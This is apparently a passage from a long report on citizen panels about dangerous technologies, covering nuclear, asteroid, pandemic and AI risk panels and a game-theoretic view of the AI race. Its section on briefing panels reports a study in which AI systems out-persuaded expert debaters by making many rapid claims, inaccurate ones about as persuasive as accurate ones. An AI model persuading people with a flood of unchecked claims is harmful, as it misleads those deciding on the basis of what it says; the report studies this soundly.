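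Discussion may not teach people to look for opposing evidence on their own. Herne, Grönlund and Söderlund (2025) tested this in *Can Organized Deliberation Reduce Confirmation Bias?* with 171 members of a citizen panel on transport in the Finnish city of Turku. Before and after the discussions, participants chose news articles about private cars to read, based on the headlines. They preferred articles that supported their own opinions, and the discussions did not reduce that preference, although their opinions did change. The study had no proper control group, but it gives organisers a reason to present both sides to members instead of relying on them to do their own research.

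### An audience hears the case for extinction

In March 2026, an audience at Harvard University answered questions about AI and extinction before and after hearing Nate Soares argue that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for 13 minutes, then talked for 35 minutes with the moderator, Harvard physicist Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments. The audience then asked questions for 13 minutes. The two speakers also ran the study, and they report its results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026).

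About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys. They estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, assuming companies developed it largely without interference. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Using the midpoint of each range, Kestin and Soares calculate that the average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people did not change their answer, while 29 raised it and 6 lowered it. The share who were very or completely confident in their estimate rose from 17% to 28%. Agreement that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, and strong agreement rose from 73% to 85%.

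People who were new to the subject changed their views most. Of the 15 who had heard a little about the arguments before, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it, and their confidence rose more than any other group's. Of the 32 who had heard a great deal, seven raised their estimate. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it.

Newcomers may have changed their estimates more because they had the most to learn and responded sensibly to new arguments, or because they believed the last persuasive speaker they heard. One detail gives some support to the second explanation. Before the event, people gave similar estimates however familiar they were with the arguments, but afterwards the less familiar gave higher ones. If newcomers would come to agree with people who already knew the arguments after reading more, then some newcomers raised their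 estimates too far. But the people who already knew the arguments may simply have been reluctant to change their minds.

On average, the change was not large. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that a danger is real should move to about 57% after seeing evidence that is 1.3 times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. An hour of argument could plausibly contain that much evidence, but whether this hour did is disputed.

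The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and its starting estimate of 50% was ten times the median of 5% that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. Although Kestin raised objections, the audience heard mainly one side, and there was no control group. The experiment therefore shows that argument can change people's estimates, but not whether it made them more accurate. It would be useful to repeat the experiment with a prominent sceptic making the opposite case to a second audience. If newcomers' estimates moved just as far in the other direction, their estimates after either talk would deserve little weight.

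By contrast, the Finnish participants, who heard two speakers on each side, were slightly more likely by the end of the day to agree that politics sometimes seems too complicated for an ordinary citizen to understand. The two surveys measured different things, so they are only loosely comparable, but if a panel becomes more certain after a briefing, the briefing may have been too simple.

### Who should brief the panel

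If people change their minds mostly while listening to witnesses, whoever chooses the witnesses has a lot of influence. Organisers could instead use an AI system, which can answer every member's questions at any hour, but it could sway members more than human experts would. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report this advantage in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*.

In the first three experiments, British participants rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI system that was trying to persuade them, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, did paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters shifted opinions by 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral subject did, and AI shifted them by 4.6 points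 more than the debaters did. AI was also better than professional fundraisers at changing opinions and at persuading people to give real money to charity.

The AI systems' advantage seems to come from producing more text and more factual claims. They wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI systems to human length and speed, they did no better than debaters who had practised against them. The limited systems made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, compared with 37 for the unrestricted ones, and the more claims a persuader made, the more people changed their minds.

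Accuracy mattered much less, since inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. Participants could hardly tell when a partner was making things up. Goldman warned that a novice may mistake fluency for knowledge, and people with no opposing witness seem to have done so here. A citizen panel has better protection, because its members hear the other side, can ask for sources and can help one another. But they would need to use these protections, since a witness who makes 40 quick claims may otherwise persuade them more than a careful witness who makes ten.

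Organisers can limit how much each side may say and ask for its factual claims in advance, so that opponents and independent checkers have time to answer them. The same rules should apply to an AI system. Hackenburg and colleagues also note that companies could tilt a debate by deciding which positions their systems will argue for. A panel considering whether to slow AI development would therefore be unwise to take its briefing from a system built by a company that the panel's decision could affect.

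Most of the effect had worn off when the researchers surveyed participants again five to ten months later. The shift caused by AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the shift caused by humans had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. This is a reason not to take a panel's final vote on the day its most impressive witness speaks, although people may forget good arguments as quickly as bad ones. A short delay may also not be enough, because the Scottish jurors' average opinion of wind power barely changed over a break of two or three weeks.

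### Very small probabilities

None of these experiments tested whether discussion makes people's judgments of very small probabilities more accurate or more coherent. The Finnish quiz covered other facts, and the lowest answer choice on the Harvard survey was "under 5%", which includes both 1 in 100 and 1 in a million.

In *How Deliberation Happens*, Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (2023) measured one kind of coherence, whether people who agree about the relevant considerations also agree about what to do. It increased in most of the 19 events they studied, which is encouraging for decisions about how much risk to accept. But a panel with this kind of coherence could still give very different chances of extinction when asked for percentages than when asked for odds, as the graduates in the earlier survey did.

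A simple experiment could assign volunteers at random to a briefing, a discussion, both or neither, and then ask them about rare hazards whose frequency is known, such as deaths from lightning. Half of each group would answer in percentages and half in odds. Researchers should measure errors in factors of ten, so an answer of 1% when the true figure is 1 in a million would be off by four factors of ten. The gap between the two halves' answers would measure coherence, and the distance from the known frequency would measure accuracy.

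The earlier experiments with risk ladders suggest that the briefing would help, because people used small probabilities better when they could compare them with those of other hazards. Discussion might help people remember and apply those comparisons. Without the briefing, discussion could easily lead everyone to agree on 1%.

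## How citizen panels have handled nuclear, asteroid and biological hazards

In most of these experiments, little depended on what the participants decided. But governments have also put real decisions about dangerous technologies to citizen panels, with billions of dollars at stake. Three of the best-known panels dealt with nuclear power or its waste, and a fourth, run with NASA, dealt with asteroids that could end civilisation.

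### South Australia and other countries' nuclear waste

In May 2016 a royal commission recommended that South Australia pursue a plan to store other countries' nuclear waste for a fee. The plan covered 138,000 tonnes of high-level waste and 390,000 cubic metres of intermediate-level waste (Green, *South Australian Citizens' Jury rejects nuclear waste dump plan*). The commission expected the project to earn over A$100 billion more than it cost.

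The government responded with the biggest consultation in the state's history, according to a speech in the records of the Parliament of South Australia (2016). A first jury of 50 people met in July and identified waste storage as the most significant proposal. A second jury of 350 then considered under what circumstances, if any, the state could take the waste. The newDemocracy Foundation, which organises such panels, chose the members by lot from people who had accepted a mass invitation.

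The second jury sat for six days over three weekends. A government agency ran the consultation under an independent advisory board, and jurors had some say in which witnesses they heard. World Nuclear News' *Citizens' Jury says no to South Australian waste disposal* reports more than 100 witnesses, including economists, safety experts and Aboriginal representatives. Jurors asked many questions about money. The profit forecast came from a single consultancy's model, whose assumptions the jury called unsubstantiated in its report.

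Two thirds of the jurors rejected the plan under any circumstances. They objected to its economics, said that Aboriginal elders had refused consent, and did not trust the government to manage the project. According to InDaily's *Nuclear citizens' jury* (2016), the jurors' report also showed a lack of faith in the commission's whole concept. There seems to be no survey of the jurors' initial views, so it is unclear how many changed their minds. In a telephone survey for the same consultation, somewhat more South Australians supported exploring the idea than opposed it.

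Eight days after the verdict, the state premier announced a referendum on the matter, according to Echo Education. The opposition came out against the plan, and the premier dropped it in 2017. Green, an anti-nuclear campaigner, had called the jury part of an attempt to manufacture support, but the jury did not produce that support.

### South Korea and two unfinished reactors

Moon Jae-in became president of South Korea in 2017 after promising to stop construction of two reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. They were about 30% complete and had reportedly cost $1.4 billion (Power Magazine, *Citizens' Jury Recommends Resuming Nuclear Construction in South Korea*). Moon's government paused the work for three months and asked a panel of citizens whether to resume. The builder expected the pause to cost about $88 million (World Nuclear News, *Citizens recommend completion of Korean units*).

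*South Korea's Nuclear Energy Debate* (The Diplomat, 2017) describes how a government-appointed committee interviewed about 20,000 people by telephone and drew 500 of them by lot. The committee balanced the group by age, sex and opinion of the reactors. The public-participation website Participedia records that 478 people attended an orientation day in September and 471 voted after a three-day meeting in October.

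In between, members studied a 70-page sourcebook. The committee wrote the chapters on the procedure and on nuclear science, and each side wrote a chapter making its case. Rival experts lectured and took questions, and members then talked in small groups. According to the committee's final report, the average score on an eight-question quiz rose from 2.8 to 6.0.

In the first survey, 36.6% wanted to resume construction, 27.6% wanted to stop and 35.8% were undecided. In the final vote, 59.5% chose to resume and 40.5% to stop (Jung 2017, *Shin-Kori reactor construction gets go-ahead*). Among people who already had an opinion at the start, 57% favoured resuming. The totals changed mainly because undecided members made up their minds, and they split in roughly the same way as everyone else. Opinion shifted more in some groups, such as members in their twenties, whose support for resuming rose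 from about 18% to 57%.

The government accepted the verdict within days, and construction resumed. It also kept its policy of phasing out nuclear power, and could cite the panel in support because 53% of members had voted to reduce the country's reliance on nuclear power.

A journalist who had campaigned on these issues objects in The Dissolve's *Nuclear twins born out of a wrong question* that Moon used the panel to end a controversy and that a democratic procedure can still give a wrong answer. Another objection is that the panel was unfair to Ulsan, the city where the reactors stand. Ulsan has a little over 2% of the country's population, so a panel that mirrors the nation has room for only about ten of its residents. Some of the later analysis also comes from people with a stake in the subject. Kim, Lee and Ngumo (2019), who examined the panel's surveys in *Analysis of the results of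 Participatory Surveys for Public Deliberation*, were at a graduate school that belongs to the nuclear industry.

### Japan after Fukushima

After the Fukushima accident of March 2011, the Japanese government asked the public whether nuclear power should supply 0%, 15%, or 20–25% of the country's electricity in 2030. Nuclear power had supplied about a quarter before the accident, so no option involved expansion.

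This consultation included a deliberative poll. James Fishkin called it the first that any government had commissioned before a national decision, according to *Nuclear Energy Policy and the National Deliberative Poll* (2014). The organisers surveyed 6,849 people by telephone, and 285 of them met in Tokyo for two days in August 2012. Yasunori Sone, a political scientist at Keio University, led the organising group. The briefing described the three options, the history of Japan's energy policy and the arguments for and against nuclear power, according to PA Times' *Energy Solutions*.

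Participants gave their opinions first by telephone, then after reading the briefing, and again at the end. Support for zero nuclear power rose from 33% to 41% and then to 47%. The Japan Times' *Nuclear option nixed by 50% on energy policy poll* (2012) concluded that the more people learned, the more they favoured zero. Learning may have caused the rise, but more than half of it came before anyone met, and there was no comparison group to rule out other influences, such as the huge weekly protests outside the prime minister's office that summer.

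Eco-Business' *Japan citizens favor zero nuclear in debate over energy options* reports that, by the end, 16% preferred the 15% option and 13% the highest one, while the rest chose more than one option. Zero was the most popular choice but fell just short of a majority. The government had also invited anyone to send written comments, and nearly nine in ten of the roughly 89,000 comments were demands for zero. Relying on those comments alone would have led the government to greatly overestimate public agreement.

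In September 2012 Japan's government adopted the goal of ending nuclear power during the 2030s. It lost an election that December, and its successor abandoned the goal. In an independent study, *Japan's 2012 National Debate on Energy and Environment Policy*, White (2015) concludes that the public had for the first time changed the direction of policy through such a process, but only briefly. Japanese researchers questioned how representative the participants were, because only about 1 in 24 of the people surveyed took part.

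### Phoenix, Boston and the asteroids

The forums on NASA's asteroid programme come closest to testing citizens on a natural existential risk. One-day forums held a week apart in November 2014 brought together 98 people in Phoenix and 88 in Boston. Participants considered how to find and deflect dangerous asteroids, as well as two plans for space missions. The fullest account is the organisers' own, *Informing NASA's Asteroid Initiative* (Tomblin, Worthington and colleagues, 2015).

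The organisers did not select members at random from the public but advertised on social media, on Craigslist and in the press. From 466 applicants, they chose people who roughly matched the population of each state, although few had left school without a diploma. They gave low priority to anyone with ties to the space industry. Even so, members most strongly endorsed learning about NASA's future missions as their reason for coming, so they probably liked space programmes more than the average American does.

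NASA paid for much of the project, helped choose the questions and reviewed outlines of the briefings. Its experts answered members' questions during the discussions. One participant complained that the briefing cards showed which mission NASA wanted them to choose.

The first session compared three ways of finding asteroids. Existing ground-based telescopes cost $10–20 million a year. A larger ground network would cost about $50 million a year for several decades, but could not look towards the sun. A space telescope would cost about $500 million. According to the cards, one or two could find virtually all hazardous asteroids within a decade. Most members (88%) made space telescopes their first choice.

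It is hard to tell whether members thought this was worth the money. Of the 27 tables, 18 mentioned cost in their written plans, but none used the figures they had received, and the only table to name a price put it at $100 million. No plan questioned the cards' description of the space telescope as the most expensive option, although the organisers had compared the telescope's one-time price with the larger ground network's yearly cost. Over thirty years, the network would cost $1.5 billion, three times the price of one telescope, excluding the telescope's running costs.

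The cards also left out the chance of an impact. If an asteroid a kilometre or more across strikes about once every half a million years, as Bostrom wrote, the chance is about 1 in 5,000 a century. According to the briefing, astronomers had already found over 95% of asteroids that large, and none was likely to threaten Earth for centuries. If the undiscovered 5% are typical, the remaining chance is about 1 in 100,000 a century. Smaller asteroids that could destroy a city or a region are more common and much harder to find, and they are the main reason for a new telescope. But a member weighing the cost against the danger would still have needed these numbers.

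### What members made of impact probabilities

The session on deflection did include probabilities. Members imagined that astronomers had found an asteroid that might hit Earth, and chose one or more responses, such as ramming it with a spacecraft, exploding a nuclear device near it, preparing people on the ground, or doing nothing. The organisers then changed one detail at a time and asked whether members would change their recommendation. Everyone considered the first asteroid below, then half considered the second and half the third.

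| Likely damage | Time to impact | Chance of impact | No action | Ram it | Nuclear blast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regional | 4 years | 75% | 4% | 67% | 57% |
| Regional | 4 years | 25% | 6% | 62% | 41% |
| Continental | 20 years | 50% | 2% | 60% | 73% |
| Continental | 20 years | 10% | 21% | 49% | 41% |
| Global | 20 years | 10% | 6% | 48% | 70% |
| Global | 20 years | 50% | 6% | 44% | 75% |
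| Global | 50–100 years | 10% | 15% | 43% | 39% |

Members took probability into account when an asteroid threatened a continent. Their support for a nuclear blast was 32 points lower when the chance of damage was 10% than when it was 50%. For an asteroid that could devastate the whole planet, the same difference hardly affected support. People in the electric shock experiment also responded little to probability when the outcome was dreadful, but here that response is easy to defend, because a 10% chance of global catastrophe already justifies almost any effort to prevent it.

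Members also seem to have cared about scale, though the order in which they saw the probabilities may have affected their answers. At a 10% chance, 21% would do nothing about continental damage and only 6% would do nothing about global damage. But the group asked about continental damage had just considered a 50% chance, so 10% may have seemed less worrying, while the group asked about global damage saw 10% first. To separate the effects of scale and order, half of each group would have had to see the numbers in the opposite order.

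A vote to do nothing about a 10% chance of continental disaster in 20 years may have meant only waiting for better data, because the ballot did not distinguish between waiting and giving up. One member recommended watching the asteroid and changing the plan if its behaviour changed. Astronomers do much the same. In February 2025 they put the chance that the asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth in 2032 at about 3%, and within about a week new observations had cut it almost to zero.

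Tomblin and colleagues found that members mentioned probabilities but did not calculate with them. The researchers cited two comments as examples of misuse. One member wrote that a lower chance of impact made the chosen strategy "even more certain", which is confused. The other wrote that using all three methods would raise the chance of success, since none was sure to work. That is correct as long as the methods do not always fail together or interfere with each other. If each works 60% of the time and they fail independently, at least one works about 94% of the time.

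The organisers also misread part of their own table. At the same 10% chance of global damage, support for a nuclear blast was 70% when the possible impact was 20 years away and 39% when it was 50 to 100 years away. Yet they wrote that the time available made no clear difference, and that support was low only when an impact seemed unlikely.

Members were better at thinking about what could go wrong. Tomblin and colleagues list 28 kinds of concern in members' written reasons about the first asteroid, and 18 of these concerns had not come from the briefing. They included a failed launch with a nuclear device on board, and whether the asteroid was solid or a loose pile of rubble. Some members still worried about radiation from an explosion in deep space after the experts had told them it posed no danger on Earth.

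The evidence that members learned is weaker than the organisers suggest. In surveys before and after taking part, members rated their own awareness, for example of an international network that detects asteroids. Unlike the Finnish quiz on nuclear power, these surveys did not test what members knew.

NASA later did several things that members had favoured. In 2015 it chose the mission plan that 76% of them preferred, in which a spacecraft would fetch a boulder from a large asteroid. It cancelled the mission two years later. It is also building an infrared space telescope to look for dangerous asteroids. But its engineers had their own reasons for both choices, and the main claims that the forums influenced NASA come from the organisers. *Bridging the Expert and Citizen Divide*, a later abstract by the organisers, says that institutional and cultural barriers still make it hard to link technical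 discussion with social and political discussion.

### Modified food and pandemic flu

Denmark has used citizen panels on technology, called consensus conferences, since 1987. In March 1999 the Danish Board of Technology, which advised parliament, convened 14 citizens to discuss genetically modified food. It chose volunteers who differed in age, education and occupation. Over two preparatory weekends the members decided which questions to ask and helped choose the experts. They then questioned the experts in public and wrote a report, in which the experts could correct only factual errors.

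The Danish panel wanted stricter rules and clear labels but did not demand a complete ban. A few months later Denmark joined four other European countries in blocking new approvals of modified crops. Public opposition was strong across much of Europe that year, so the government might well have blocked them without the panel. *Publics at the Technology Table* (Einsiedel, Jelsøe and Breck, 2001) compares the Danish conference with similar ones that Canada and Australia held on the same subject in the same month. The panels differed over how cautious to be, but all three wanted better labelling and stronger regulation.

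In 2005, American health officials asked citizens which people should be vaccinated first in a flu pandemic if there was not enough vaccine for everyone. About 250 people took part in meetings in Georgia, Massachusetts, Nebraska and Oregon, and representatives of interested organisations met as a separate panel. The project's report, *Citizen Voices on Pandemic Flu Choices* (2005), says the participants strongly agreed that the first aim should be to keep society functioning by vaccinating people such as health workers and the police. Protecting those most likely to die came second.

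The government's expert advisers had ranked these aims in the opposite order earlier that year. Neither group was factually wrong, because they were deciding what the vaccine was for. Federal guidance in 2008 gave more weight to essential workers, although officials had consulted many other people by then. The pandemic panels considered a global disaster but, like the Danish panel, did not have to judge how likely it was.

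### How well members used the evidence

Panel members in South Korea and in the asteroid forums could follow a technical argument and often added sensible points of their own. They were much less reliable with numbers. In the asteroid forums, participants had cards listing the costs of the telescopes, but no group used those figures correctly.

The South Australian jurors had a harder task, because they had to judge a forecast rather than understand a machine. Their doubts about the profits look reasonable. Nobody had ever run such a business, so nobody knew what other countries would pay, and consultants who reviewed the forecast for the state parliament that month also questioned important assumptions in it. Even without a rival model, the jurors could see that the whole case depended on a single set of assumptions. Goldman's advice to check experts' interests and independence would also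 have led them to question that dependence.

The people who ran the asteroid forums specialised in public deliberation about science, but they also made numerical mistakes. They marked a correct statement about probability as an error and gave a misleading comparison of costs. A panel whose briefing contains such mistakes will probably repeat them, however carefully it deliberates.

### Trust, consent and the wishes of governments

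None of the three nuclear panels had to estimate the chance of an accident. The South Australians objected mainly over money, trust and consent. In South Korea, almost all members said safety had mattered to their decision, but nearly as many said the same about a reliable electricity supply.

Trust bears on the probability of harm, so members who cite it are addressing the technical question, although some critics would say they are avoiding it. Nuclear waste stays dangerous for far longer than any government has lasted, and its safety depends partly on whether its keepers maintain the site and admit mistakes. In July 2012 the Japanese parliament's investigation called Fukushima a man-made disaster and blamed collusion between the government, the regulator and the plant's owner. A person who trusted the regulator less after reading that had good reason to think another accident more likely.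 Consent is a separate question of who may impose a danger on whom, which no estimate of the danger can settle.

All three nuclear panels disappointed the people in power. The South Australian government wanted to explore the waste plan, and its jury rejected it. Moon wanted to stop the reactors, and his panel recommended finishing them. In Japan, policymakers who meant to keep nuclear power had expected most people to agree with them, according to the press analysis *Support for nuke-free Japan defies government calculations*. These results are evidence against the suspicion that whoever sets up a panel can easily get the verdict they want. This evidence is weaker than it seems, though, because people are more likely to write about a panel that surprises its government than about one that approves what an agency had already planned. Well-run panels are also more likely to have a published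 report.

### Whether a recent disaster decided the result

In October 2017, a South Korean citizen panel voted to finish building nuclear reactors near Gyeongju, despite recent disasters that might have turned it against nuclear power. The Fukushima accident had happened in neighbouring Japan six years earlier, and the strongest earthquake then on record in South Korea had struck Gyeongju in September 2016.

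The Japanese panel is harder to judge. It met 17 months after the Fukushima accident, when tens of thousands of people still could not go home and support for zero nuclear power was higher than ever. If participants had only been reacting to frightening memories, reading about energy prices and supply might have made them less opposed to nuclear power, but their opposition grew. However, the briefing also reminded them of the accident, so it could have increased their fear as well as informing them.

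Members of the asteroid forums cited as evidence the asteroid that exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in February 2013. It was about 20 metres across and injured about 1,500 people. At one table in Phoenix, a woman argued that the world needed a better detection system because nobody had seen the asteroid coming. It had approached from the direction of the sun, where telescopes on the ground cannot look, so the event was relevant evidence for putting a telescope in space. It was weaker evidence about large asteroids, which are easier to see and which astronomers have mostly found.

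### Opposite verdicts on nuclear power

The Korean panel chose to finish two nuclear reactors, the Japanese panel leaned towards having no reactors, and the South Australian panel refused nuclear waste. They were answering different questions, so their different answers don't show that such panels are unpredictable. The Korean reactors were already 30% complete. The money already spent was no reason to continue, but finishing a reactor costs less than starting a new one, and cancelling would also bring costs. The Japanese were choosing an energy policy for 2030, and the South Australians were considering whether to accept a danger that other countries had created.

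The Korean and Japanese panels agreed more when their questions were more alike. The Korean panel voted to reduce the country's reliance on nuclear power in the long run. A person could consistently support that and the completion of two reactors, as long as no more were built. In Japan, at least 63% chose a nuclear share of either zero or 15%, and either would have meant a large reduction.

Although this makes the verdicts compatible, they could still be wrong. No later event will show whether South Australia should have taken the waste, since that depends on how people value money, safety and the wishes of Aboriginal communities. Even decades without an accident at Shin-Kori would be weak evidence that the danger was as small as the plant's supporters said. A better test of reliability is whether similar panels give the same answer to the same question.

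The asteroid forums come close to that test, because the Phoenix and Boston groups had the same briefing and schedule. Their support for space telescopes was almost identical, at 88% and 89%. On the choice between two space missions, 62% in Phoenix and 91% in Boston preferred the plan to fetch a boulder. Chance alone would rarely produce so large a gap if everyone voted independently, but people at the same table influence one another, and one persuasive member can change seven votes. Both cities still chose the same plan because overall support for it was high. If opinion had been more evenly divided, a 29-point gap could easily have led the two panels to choose different plans.

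## Citizen panels on AI and the case for asking them about catastrophic risk

The nuclear panels and the asteroid forums each considered a particular danger. Organisers of AI panels have usually asked broader questions, such as what people want from the technology, and members have replied with proposals about jobs, schools and privacy. No panel drawn by lot seems to have focused on human extinction.

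### The Swiss assembly of 2025

In November 2025, 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland spent two weekends discussing AI at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne. The EPFL AI Center ran the assembly with the University of Geneva, and Demoscan, an association that specialises in panels chosen by lot, designed the procedure. The fullest account is the Center's own, *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026).

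The organisers wrote to 7,000 random addresses. They received 734 completed questionnaires, and 177 of these respondents were willing and able to attend all four days, so only about 1 in 40 of the people invited volunteered. The organisers drew the 40 members from these volunteers, weighting the draw by age, sex, education and political outlook. This corrected for some differences. Among the volunteers, 49% had a degree, compared with 44% of all respondents and 37.5% of the final group. People politically well to the right were still slightly underrepresented, at 8% of members compared with 11% of respondents.

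The questionnaire did ask about loss of control, and 63% of respondents were greatly worried that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable. More were greatly worried about hacking (81%), deepfakes (77%) and loss of privacy (65%), and fewer about job losses (59%) and biased decisions (50%). The EPFL AI Center's *AI, good servant, bad master* reports that when respondents could choose up to two priorities for Swiss policy, 40% chose preventing uncontrolled AI, almost as many as chose ethics and transparency.

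On the first day, Marcel Salathé, who co-directs the AI centre, explained the history of AI, how it works, what data and energy it needs, and what Switzerland was doing in the field. Two members of the national parliament then discussed regulation, data security and how far Switzerland should depend on foreign technology. Salathé and Olga Baranova of CH++, a Swiss technology association, spoke on the second day. The organisers do not list loss of control as a subject of any of these sessions, though members could have asked about it.

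By the end of the first weekend, the members had sorted their concerns into eight groups. They cut these to five and wrote 20 proposals, including a federal office for AI, a tax on providers whose systems cause lasting job losses, a label for work made by humans, an independent body to audit AI systems, and a task force on cybercrime. None of the proposals listed deals with losing control of AI or with a catastrophe. The closest the members came was in the preamble, where they asked for limits on how far AI systems can make decisions on their own, mainly because they worried that people would become dependent on AI and lose the freedom to choose.

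It is hard to say why a danger that worried 63% of respondents led to no proposal. Some people may tick "very concerned" when a survey mentions a danger but never raise it themselves. Twice as many Britons, for example, picked AI from a list of threats to humanity as named it unprompted. Members may also have thought Switzerland could do little about the danger, or kept to the subjects their speakers had covered. To tell these explanations apart, the organisers could have added one session on loss of control, with speakers who disagreed about it, and seen whether proposals followed.

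The organisers also left the 63% figure out of both the report's summary and the centre's announcement, which go straight from privacy at 65% to jobs at 59%. This was probably an oversight, since the announcement does give the 40% figure. But it shows how easily people can leave a subject out of a discussion without meaning to.

### Whoever chooses the experts

Critics of citizen panels often object that whoever picks the experts can steer the result. The Swiss assembly is a mild example. The AI centre helped pay for the event and supplied its main speaker. The members then asked for lasting public funding for AI research, naming EPFL and a Swiss language model that EPFL helped build. They also reported a more favourable view of AI at the end than at the start.

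None of this shows that anyone steered the members. Respondents to the survey already trusted universities more than any other organisation to develop AI responsibly, so the members may have needed no encouragement. They rated the EPFL team's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11. But people can notice that a speaker is biased more easily than that one is missing, so the rating is weak evidence that the briefing covered everything it should have.

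Panels on other hazards have already found good ways to answer this objection. In South Korea each side wrote its own chapter of the briefing, and in Denmark panel members helped choose the experts. A panel on AI risk could let a researcher who expects catastrophe and one who dismisses it each pick half the witnesses. Someone would still have to choose those two researchers, but it's much easier to check whether two people disagree than whether one person is neutral.

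### Other panels on AI

Sixty people drawn by lot met in Belgium over three weekends in 2024, while the country held the presidency of the Council of the European Union. The first weekend was in Brussels in February, according to DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes citizens' assemblies. The panel was asked what part AI should play in the EU's plans, not whether it could cause human extinction.

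The People's Panel on AI was much smaller, with 11 members of the English public. It met in London in 2023, around the time of Britain's AI Safety Summit. Governments discussed catastrophic risk at the summit, but the panel's organisers had a different aim. In *Let's give people power over AI*, Tennison and Davies present the panel as a way to give everyone a say in how workplaces and communities use AI.

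Companies have run larger exercises. Besides its 2022 forum on bullying, Meta held forums on generative AI in 2023 and 2024, each with more than 1,000 people from several countries. Participants discussed, for example, whether chatbots should identify themselves and how long companies should keep data. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project collected principles for an AI model from about 1,000 Americans, and Landemore reports that a model trained on them was less biased in some respects than the standard one. OpenAI paid ten teams to design ways of consulting the public. None of these exercises was designed to measure how much risk of catastrophe people would accept.

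A company that sponsors a forum chooses the question and can ignore the answer. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution, the document that describes how its models should behave. A small internal team wrote it, with advice from outside experts and from the model. In *Let the Public Govern AI*, Siu (2025) complains that a few people behind closed doors often decide how AI systems behave. The complaint is fair, although she helps run the Stanford laboratory that worked on Meta's 2022 forum and so has an interest in seeing more forums held.

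Tech Policy Press' *Toward Representative AI Governance* names the Snohomish Civic Assembly on AI and the Utah Common Ground Panels on AI as American examples. Local panels like these are unlikely to discuss extinction, because a county or state can set rules for its own offices but has little influence on how fast the leading companies improve their models.

One group did discuss extinction directly, but its members were not chosen by lot. Project Save the World, a peace organisation, ran a five-week inquiry in the autumn of 2025 for 15 people who paid to take part. Peace Magazine's *Deliberating About Artificial Intelligence* (2026) prints the final session, which eight of them attended. One member, a Russian interpreter, said that even a risk of 2% or 5% would be too high to accept. A professor replied that nobody could measure the danger, though both agreed that it was serious. The interpreter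 had decided how much risk to accept without settling on an estimate, as some of the forecasters in the 2023 project on AI did.

This session is poor evidence of what the public would conclude. People who pay for a course on AI risk are probably worried already, and the moderator introduced the question by describing three famous scientists' warnings without naming anyone who disagreed. Even so, the group had reservations about the most drastic option. In Peace Magazine's *Project Save the World’s “AI Risk Inquiry” Final Recommendations* (2026), members call a pause in AI development ideal but unrealistic, and say they could not agree whether companies should publish their models for anyone to download. They also ask for a global citizens' assembly on AI.

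### The race as a stag hunt

The most ambitious plan for a panel also involves a global assembly. In September 2026, Landemore and Tang argued that AI companies, like the United States and China, race because they fear their rivals. Each company can say that if it slows down, China will win, so an agreement between the two countries would remove the companies' best excuse.

They compare both races to a stag hunt, a game named after a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. The hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Any hunter can leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, and then the others go hungry. Everyone prefers the stag, but a hunter who doubts that the others will stay goes after the hare.

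The values in the table are invented. The first number in each cell is how good the outcome is for the United States, and the second is how good it is for China.

| | China slows | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US slows | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| US races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Each country does best by matching what it expects the other to do, since slowing down is worth 4 rather than 3 if the other slows down, and racing is worth 2 rather than 0 if the other races. Suppose the United States thinks that China will slow down with probability q. On average, slowing down is then worth 4q to the United States, while racing is worth 3q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + q. Slowing down is better only if q is above two thirds. Two countries that both want to slow down, but are each only 60% sure that the other will, will therefore both race.

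Landemore and Tang conclude that the countries need assurance rather than a world government to force them. They think this requires a way to verify that others have slowed down and a witness that all sides believe. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, but a rival government has little reason to trust evaluators whom the companies engage and who apply the companies' own safety limits. Landemore and Tang therefore want the witness to be a citizens' assembly that represents humanity.

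### Whether the race is a stag hunt

Assurance works only if each country would prefer a shared slowdown to a lead. If a lead were worth 5 instead of 3, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does. Proof that China had slowed down would then make racing more attractive to the United States, because it could gain 5 by racing instead of 4 by slowing down too.

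Which game the countries are playing depends partly on how dangerous they think AI is. Suppose a lead is worth 5 if all goes well and −15 if it ends in catastrophe. With a 10% chance of catastrophe, a lead is worth 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 15 = 3 on average, as in the table. With a 2% chance it is worth 4.6, which is more than the 4 from a shared slowdown. The two are equal at 5%. Leaders who put the chance below 5% would therefore race even if they trusted the other countries to slow down.

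Their public statements fit either game. According to Hendrix, President Trump told reporters in September that "whoever wins AI, wins", which suggests that he values a lead very highly. Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026) notes that a White House adviser told companies they were free to slow down on their own, and that China's foreign ministry warned against fearmongering and "vicious competition". The ministry was partly answering Amodei's call for continued limits on China's access to advanced chips. A government that wanted a slowdown but distrusted its rival might say the same things as one that wanted to win. Amodei fits the stag hunt better, since he wants to slow down, but only as far as America's lead over China allows.

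An assembly might also change the incentive to race. Landemore argues that governments and companies would damage their reputations by ignoring a widely supported set of principles. That damage could matter even in a prisoner's dilemma, if it were large enough. The South Australian government dropped its nuclear waste plan after its citizens' jury rejected it, but that government answered to the same public the jury came from. A global assembly would not have that leverage over the US or Chinese government.

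### What citizens could witness

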